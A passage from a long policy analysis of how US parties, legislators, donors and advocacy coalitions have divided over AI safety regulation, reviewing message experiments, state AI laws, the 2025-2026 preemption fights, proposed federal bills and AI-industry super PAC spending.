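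The evidence from the petitions is weaker. Of every 100 people in the control group, 12 chose the optimistic petition, 16 the balanced one and 17 the pessimistic one. After the balanced statement, the figures were about 9, 17 and 16. Among people who chose a petition, the share choosing the balanced one rose from 36% to 42%, but mainly because fewer people chose the other two. The statement may have made some people more moderate, or just less interested in signing.

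Some groups also responded differently from the average. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Older people vote at high rates, so a party might care more about their response than about the average response.

### Why parties might avoid AI, and why they haven't

The researchers think these results help explain why parties had said so little about AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters and get their own side to act. Speeches about AI mostly seemed to do the opposite, since two of the three made people less willing to sign anything and opinion moved towards the middle. It is also unclear who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so a party can't be sure whom to appeal to. Warnings about jobs also did little to increase support for the policies that parties usually offer in response.

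Battiston and colleagues' account of the United States was already dated when their paper came out on 2 March 2026. They had measured the American parties' interest in AI from the parties' 2024 platforms and their leaders' Facebook posts up to November 2025. Since then, Trump has come out against all AI regulation, and candidates have fought over data centres. The Hill had published *Battle over AI regulation hits the airwaves ahead of midterms* (2026) less than two weeks before the paper came out.

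The argument also has a problem besides the dates. A party that wants to campaign against AI would give the pessimistic speech, not the balanced or optimistic one, and the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention without making people less willing to sign a petition. The optimistic speech could also suit a party that favours AI. Among Americans, it cut willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 5.2 points, and a politician who wants less regulation would presumably welcome opponents losing interest.

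The point about uncertainty is more convincing. Data centres may have become a campaign issue so quickly because it is easy to identify who lives next to a planned one, while it is hard to predict whose job AI will take in ten years.

### Messages about the environment

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI and energy on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. A control group read nothing. The text credited the information to either a scientist or a news article. Everyone answered on scales from −100 to 100.

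The messages changed beliefs much more than they changed views on regulation. The positive message raised expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered them by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 in the control group. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points and the positive one lowered it by 4.2, though the fall could be chance. The rise is also borderline, because the researchers had predicted a rise beforehand and tested only for one. If they had tested for a change in either direction, the result would have been just short of statistical significance.

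Support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling changed more, rising 15.4 points after the positive message. That message was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies are for. A general warning about AI leaves people to work out for themselves why a particular law would help, so a campaign for AI safety might do better to explain the connection.

Information from a scientist had almost the same effect as information from a news article. But neither source represents a party, so we can infer little about how people would respond to a senator. Brodeur and colleagues also don't list party among the variables they measured. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment. A message about electricity use could widen that gap if it mainly reached people who were already worried, or narrow it if more Republicans changed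 their minds because fewer of them expected harm to begin with.

### Extinction, jobs, children and weapons

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to warn of human extinction or talk about harms that are already happening. One objection to extinction warnings is that they might distract the public from problems such as discrimination by AI systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found no such effect. According to the University of Zurich, where they work, people stayed alert to present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This answers the objection, but extinction warnings may still fail to win support for a law.

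Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should mostly leave extinction out of their messages. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about extinction ranked lowest. The three messages about children all did about equally well, so this theme seems to depend less on wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

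The researchers call this an experimental validation, but it didn't test persuasion. Everyone chose among the same messages and there was no control group, so the ranking can't show that any message changed anyone's mind. Because the method only compares messages with one another, even the message ranked last could be persuasive. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risks, though that gives them no obvious reason to favour messages about jobs over messages about extinction.

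Message research often mixes methods. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on 8,255 people, but that total includes people who took part in short interviews and group discussions as well as survey experiments. Only the experiments can show that a frame caused a change.

There is better evidence that talking about jobs can raise support for regulation. Besides the result from Battiston and colleagues, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers raised support for regulating AI among people who knew more about technology. Those people may have found it easier to see how regulation could protect jobs.

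National security arguments could raise or lower support for AI regulation, because fear of AI-assisted weapons is a reason for stricter rules and fear of China is the usual reason for looser ones. Outside AI, warnings about China have made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy by similar amounts. Framing AI as a security issue might therefore avoid dividing the parties but still reduce support for a safety law.

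Religious arguments might appeal to conservatives who are unmoved by complaints about tycoons. Pope Leo's statement got the most agreement in Toscano and Stone's survey, but that survey had no control group either. To test this, researchers could show conservatives the same AI law and vary only the argument for it. Some would read that people should not hand moral decisions to machines, and others that the law would prevent discrimination. Researchers call it moral reframing when someone argues for a policy from values the audience already holds.

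### Repetition, replies and fading

Most of these results come from people who read one message and answered questions immediately afterward. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. If the groups were of similar size, the margin of error was about 5 points, so the survey might have missed a small lasting effect. The presidential election also took place between the two surveys, which would have made a paragraph by a fictitious politician hard to remember.

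Campaigns repeat their messages for months. Repetition could sustain a message's effect, or people could stop listening. An experiment that shows people a single message can't measure which happens.

In politics, opponents also reply to each other's messages. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues came closest to testing this with its balanced speech, which gave the same reader both sides' arguments. That speech raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, almost exactly the sum of the pessimistic speech's 6.7 and the optimistic speech's −2.6. This suggests that the two arguments partly cancel out and that the pessimistic one is stronger. But the balanced speech presented one politician calmly weighing both sides, so the result may not hold when two politicians attack each other.

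Other researchers have also shown the same people opposing arguments. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) included competing frames in an experiment on support for developing, funding and banning AI, but it took place before ChatGPT, when most people had much less experience of AI to weigh against a message. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave survey respondents background information and arguments for and against each AI policy before asking their opinion. This is a good way to learn what people think after hearing both sides, but it can't show how much either argument changed their views, because everyone read both.

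### Effects by party

An average effect, like a flat national figure, can hide opposite movements in the two parties. A message that raised support for an AI law by 10 points among Democrats and lowered it by 10 among Republicans would appear to have no effect on average.

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between left and right in how people responded, but this is only limited reassurance. Their American sample had roughly 440 people planning to vote Democratic and 370 planning to vote Republican for each of the four versions, so the difference between the two parties' responses has a margin of error of about 9 points. If Democrats had responded 8 points more strongly than Republicans, which is more than the average effect of the pessimistic speech, the study would probably not have detected it.

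*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), a trial registered in August, has a similar limitation. Participants think about their economic group, their cultural group, or neither before giving their views on AI policy and dividing $100 among four organisations. The results could show whether people treat AI differently when they have their culture in mind rather than their income. But with 600 to 800 participants, the trial can reliably detect a difference between groups of people only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a short writing or thinking exercise.

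### The missing test of party cues

No published experiment seems to have tested how attaching a party's or a leader's name to an AI safety proposal affects support for it. This gap is surprising because much of the argument about keeping AI safety bipartisan depends on that effect.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told Americans about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. An earlier version of the paper reports that 41% of the 1,477 respondents who were much fonder of Republicans than of Democrats agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. That is a lot of support for a drastic policy, though these respondents were taking part in a study about AI deception. The study presented the parties as users of AI, not as sponsors of a law, so it doesn't directly test how party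 sponsorship affects support for AI legislation.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that randomly varies both the content and the source of a media message. This design can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who makes it. The messages concern racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, rather than a particular safety law with a sponsor.

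Ma and Miles (2025) described an imaginary free trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported or opposed it. People supported the agreement significantly less when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. Support for AI safety laws may be just as vulnerable to party cues, since few voters know much about the details of trade or AI policy.

An AI version could give everyone the same description of a law, such as a requirement that companies let outside experts test their most powerful models before release. Each respondent would see it with one of six labels: no sponsor, Trump in favour, Trump against, Democratic leaders in favour, Democratic leaders against, or sponsors from both parties. Half of each group could also read a reply from an opponent, and everyone could answer again a month later.

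Researchers would need to take some care in labeling AI policies with Trump's position. Barber and Pope could use his real statements because he had taken both sides of many issues. On AI, he has opposed regulation but also welcomed voluntary commitments from companies, so researchers could truthfully show him supporting some safety measures and opposing others, but perhaps not both supporting and opposing the same one. To test both positions on a single law, they might have to present his position as hypothetical, which would probably weaken the cue.

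The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect within one party, researchers need about 400 of its supporters for each label. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two parties' reactions, they need about 800 from each party for each label, because the estimates of both reactions have sampling error. A study with six labels and two parties would need about 9,600 people, fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

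The most useful comparison would be between the law with no sponsor named and the same law with Democratic sponsors. If Republican support fell sharply, advocates would have reason to worry more about who introduces a bill than how they describe it. If support barely changed, they could accept help from whichever party offered it first.

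## How legislators and party leaders have divided over AI

Politicians have backed AI laws since at least 2019. Idaho, Illinois and Colorado regulated some uses of AI before ChatGPT came out, when neither party had a settled position on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff use those laws and a survey of state legislators in *How New Issues Become Polarized* to work out why some AI proposals split the parties and others did not.

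A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew responses from 129 of them, about 2%, in 44 states. Those who answered are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties did not differ significantly on when to start, but with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could easily have missed a gap of 15 points.

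Some gaps between the parties were large. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, as did 65% and 29% on autonomous weapons.

### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues describe four partisan triggers, meaning features of a policy debate that set off existing party loyalties. The triggers are how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue becomes part of.

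How legislators defined the problem was decisive for a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could let in racial bias, but one opponent denied this. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasized transparency, complaining that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept one that opened its documents to the public, and passed the bill unanimously.

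In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that companies must notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required companies to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small bloc of Republicans voted against it.

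In Colorado, two AI bills drew different witnesses and divided the parties differently. In 2021 legislators debated a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics backed a bill to restrict facial recognition, and the only two witnesses against it came from the security industry. Republicans were divided on that bill, even though its restrictions were stronger.

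The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep it from becoming another fight over law enforcement. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which advocates look for the policy field where their proposal will meet the least resistance. Something similar happened in Idaho, where a civil liberties lawyers' group told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed the bill there became interested once it concerned the government's use of technology as well as crime.

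Industry interests also contributed to Idaho's unanimity. A trade group for bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail, helped to draft the bill. Republican legislators in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as voices to listen to on AI. Listening to companies usually works against regulation, but it can favour regulation when an established industry sees AI as a threat.

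Four cases are too few to separate the effects of the triggers. The Illinois amendment introduced race as well as a new tool, and the two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, their policy field and whether they regulated companies or the government. Every bill in the study also became law, so the study includes none that a partisan trigger defeated. The evidence is strongest for policy tools, because the survey separately found a wide party gap on formal regulation.

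Jacobson and colleagues think cooperation narrowed after 2022 because AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions, AI developers learned to lobby in a coordinated way, and legislators moved from mild rules to stronger ones. Some of the early agreement may have been shallow. Democrats could vote to require a notice to job applicants as a first step towards real regulation, while Republicans could vote for the same notice in the hope of avoiding such regulation.

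A survey of local officials, however, found the parties moving closer together just after ChatGPT came out. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. If about 200 officials from each party answered each time, the margin of error for that change is about 12 points, so the narrowing is probably real. Democrats and Republicans also had similar expectations of AI's effects, and differed more on how to respond to them. The 2023 survey took place before Trump returned to office and made AI a priority, and local officials have much less contact with AI lobbyists than members of Congress do.

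### Republicans against preemption

Republicans have disagreed most openly over preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove this moratorium, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment.

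Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn failed. Better evidence of a Republican split comes from before the vote, when Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri attacked the moratorium and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it.

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws late in 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, argued that an executive order could not override state legislation, and kept asking his own legislature for AI rules. In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, that would make AI developers publish safety plans. DeSantis and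 Fiefia had conservative reasons to resist, since Republicans have long defended the powers of the states and many of the laws at stake protect children. Polls suggest that many Republican voters agree with them.

In 2026 the argument over preemption moved back to Congress, and for much of the year it divided both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that included preemption, according to the research institute LawAI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had motivated her. Their draft, released in June, combined safety rules for the most advanced models with a freeze on state laws, as the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats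 supported it, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

### The White House accord and the bills of late 2026

Trump has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 he ordered agencies to set up a system where developers could let the government examine advanced models before wider release, and the order stated that this did not authorise compulsory licensing. In September he signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

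Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require such measures. The table lists the lead sponsors of the main bills, based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) and *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (MeriTalk).

| Bill | Democrats | Republicans | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
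| FRONTIER Act, original version | Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte | Transparency and independent assessments for large developers; limits on new state rules |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Lori Trahan | None yet | Government can block dangerous models; stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | None | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer | Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
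| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer | Mike Lawler | The National Security Agency reviews models before release |

The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests how much preemption influences which legislators sign on to a bill. The original bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Preemption may not be Obernolte's only objection, because Trahan also added rules on AI systems that help build new models. Hashim and colleagues report that the two legislators are still talking.

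None of the three most comprehensive bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, overrides stronger state laws, which is closer to what DeSantis wants than to what Trump wants. Maloy, who represents Utah, said in a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". A bill that respects state laws may therefore lose Republicans who want a single national standard, as it has so far lost Obernolte, and gain others who distrust Washington, such as Maloy.

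In the Senate, Hawley has worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut on an AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that in September the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it. In November, Republicans and Democrats in the House started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen members, with Moran as one of its leaders.

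Democrats disagree about how far AI regulation should go. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Pramila Jayapal's plan goes well beyond safety. It would require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to get permission from Congress to operate and to include a union representative on their boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Few Republicans are likely to support that, and adding such terms to a safety bill would create a partisan trigger of the kind Jacobson and colleagues describe. Senate Democrats have also argued over whether to create a special AI committee, a dispute mostly about who gets to write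 the bills.

From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted for a safety bill, it would still need 4 Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Only four House Republicans have put their names to any of the bills in the table, and one of them has not accepted the current version of his bill.

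Wiblin, who wants strong rules, thinks 60 votes are possible and that Congress is less partisan on AI than one might expect. Cruz gave this view some support in November, when he told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Overriding a veto looks much harder, because Republicans would have to vote openly against their own president.

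### Money for both parties

The AI industry's political money has gone to both parties, mostly through two rival networks of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of differing state ones. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

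Both networks planned from the start to work with both parties. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission, in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First, which also has a super PAC for Republican candidates.

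Advertisements from AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that one ad from Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future also supported, a "MAGA warrior". Voters would have learned about the candidates' party loyalty from these ads, but not about either party's position on AI.

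The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million by including other groups that favour safety rules. Lasher told both companies behind the money that he would not take his cues from either. After the race, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, amid protests from OpenAI's staff.

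Over the whole election, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, which its candidates would probably have won anyway, so its higher success rate does not show that voters preferred light regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much safe seats can distort a success rate. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

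Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. One late exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats did unexpectedly well in most of the country, so her defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI money. The Democrats' strong showing may also explain why Public First had more success with them than with Republicans.

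The money has not bought much loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who will succeed DeSantis in Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI rules. McAdams, one of its main Democratic beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. On the other side, Public First supported Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, but she had already introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks, so the group may have backed her because of views she already held.

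### Between the parties or within them?

Until about the middle of 2026, AI mainly divided members of the same party. Republican governors and senators defeated a moratorium that Republican leaders wanted, three members of each party backed a draft that other Democrats rejected, and the two AI networks had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary. Republicans are still divided over restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Trump administration approved large sales of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but by November the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, had joined Democratic leaders in supporting new limits.

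The best evidence that the division now runs between the parties comes from the autumn campaign. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes Democrats across the country who ran against data centres and technology billionaires, and won. The billionaires had mostly backed Republicans. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone, while Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. Some of that money probably went through Leading the Future, which supported both parties, so the tilt may be smaller than these totals suggest. Still, the donations give Democrats an obvious reason to distrust the industry and Republicans an obvious reason not to offend it.

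The dispute over binding federal rules also looks increasingly partisan. Trump opposes them, and Democrats lead all of the main bills. Most Democrats support binding rules but disagree about how strict they should be. Republicans are still arguing about whether to have any, and an unknown number of Republican legislators fall between Trump and the Democrats. On the powers of the states, however, the most important split is still among Republicans.

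Sponsorship is an imperfect guide to how Congress would vote. Legislators often support bills they did not sponsor, and Democrats had more reason to write ambitious bills once they expected to control Congress. Some AI-related measures can still attract large majorities. In a first vote in November, the Senate backed a bill to speed up federal permits and shield households from the energy costs of data centres by 73 to 25, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But that bill does not address the safety of AI models, and neither chamber has yet voted on any of the bills in the table.

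If nearly all Republicans in Congress voted against an AI safety bill that nearly all Democrats supported, the vote would probably also affect voters, since people in Levendusky's experiment followed their party more consistently once they saw Congress clearly divided. At present, Republicans who pay attention hear Trump reject AI regulation while Hawley, DeSantis and Maloy each defend some form of it. A party-line vote would give them a much clearer cue.

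## Strategies for keeping AI safety out of party conflict

Most AI safety campaigners want to avoid a party-line vote on the issue. They have recruited allies from both parties, sent each party messengers it trusts, and looked for arguments that appeal to one side without putting off the other. Hardly anyone has measured how well these strategies work, so the best available evidence is how the campaigns turned out.

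### Joint statements by unlikely allies

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both backed the statement on 22 October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and evangelical leaders.

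Such a list is meant to keep the demand from being identified with either party. But a Democrat who hears only that Bannon wants to restrict AI may become suspicious, as may a Republican who hears only about Rice. Signatures also don't force anyone to act. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that AI companies ignored the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt in training.

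The October statement is very short, which probably helped it attract such different signers. They disagree about what to do next. In September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event the institute organised in Washington, but they wanted measures that would be hard to combine. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

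A longer document exposes more of these differences. In January 2026, about 90 church leaders, union representatives, progressives and Trump supporters met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 33 principles include off-switches for powerful systems, legal liability for developers and no legal personhood for AI. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles but added demands, such as stronger collective bargaining, that many of the conservative signers would probably not have agreed to.

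Broad alliances have been most successful at blocking legislation. The populist right helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, which the lobbyist Mark Beall, in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, calls the technology industry's first such defeat in recent memory. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the alliance behind that victory is good at mobilising against lax policy but is hard to redirect and agrees less on substance. Members of an alliance can block a bill for different reasons, but to pass one they have to agree on its text.

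### Separate messengers for each party

The Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying organisation, tried giving each side its own messenger. It helped create Humans First, which went public in March 2026 with a conservative wing under Amy Kremer and a progressive wing under the organiser Alexander McCoy, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Kremer had led Tea Party bus tours and helped organise the rally that preceded the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. That record makes it hard for Republicans to question her loyalty to Trump and would make many Democrats refuse to work with her.

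The two wings stayed together for about a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group chaired by Kremer, and the progressive wing began to split off. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right operate differently and that "our lexicon is different". She told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that this is harder if those leaders have official ties to the other side.

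Attacks on the group's funding seem to have contributed to the split. The Center had lent Humans First money to get started. The Center had received over $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving, which has roots in effective altruism and is also Transformer's main funder. Critics on the right called Humans First an "astroturf" group, meaning a paid campaign posing as a popular one. David Sacks called it "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. Kremer replied that she had never taken money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances Coefficient Giving.

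Dropping the progressives did not end the attacks. By August, conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, and a source told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. An openly conservative group with no history of shared funding might have had an easier time, because its opponents would have had less to reveal.

A partisan messenger does not always put off the other side. Before a July protest against a data centre in New Jersey, some progressives emailed the local organiser with concerns about the politics of Humans First, a co-host. But Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties at the protest, and few of them knew much about the group beyond its name. They had come over a data centre near their homes. People have no such personal reason to overlook who is leading a campaign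 for a national law on testing AI models.

### Children, national security and faith

**Child safety** has attracted the most even support in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and eight Democrats and four other Republicans have co-sponsored it, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). The main objection is about civil liberties. Companies would have to check every user's age, for instance by asking for official ID, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that this could link each conversation to a verified identity. This risk worries people on both the left and the libertarian right, so it should not turn the bill into a party fight.

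Still, a popular cause with sponsors in both parties can fail. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reports that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled. A ban on AI companions for children would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that Brad Carson of Public First thinks supporters of federal rules may have to compromise on whether bills cover only existential risks or also liability and children's chatbots. Including children's chatbots could attract more legislators, but it would also draw the bills into the dispute over age checks.

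**National security** arguments are aimed mostly at Republicans. In May 2026, Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies urged him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, warned of bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and called their position "America First", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By using Trump's slogan, they could disagree with his policy without seeming disloyal.

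Opponents of regulation also appeal to national security, as House Speaker Mike Johnson did in September when he warned of losing the race with China. Democrats may dislike the security argument, particularly if it leads to Bannon's proposal on Chinese nationals. They might also hesitate to give the Trump administration power over which models companies can release, after its treatment of Anthropic.

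**Religious and human-dignity appeals** present AI as a threat to what makes human life valuable. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the October statement, called building superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Joe Allen, who worked for Bannon's show *War Room* and helped conceive Humans First, warns Christians about transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond human limits. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a transhumanist project to replace the human person and the family.

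These appeals give religious conservatives their own reason to want limits on AI. Secular progressives may worry that a campaign to defend the family will expand to other issues. Some people would also object to permanently ruling out legal personhood for AI, because they think future systems could have interests that matter morally. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* grants that arguments about dignity have philosophical merit but doubts that they move many voters, and recommends populism instead.

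### Technology billionaires and jobs

Populists on both sides already distrust large technology companies. Kremer (2026), writing in The Washington Times, told "Big AI billionaires" that the MAGA movement was not for sale. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports that Sanders named Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel, and asked whether they stay up at night worrying about working people.

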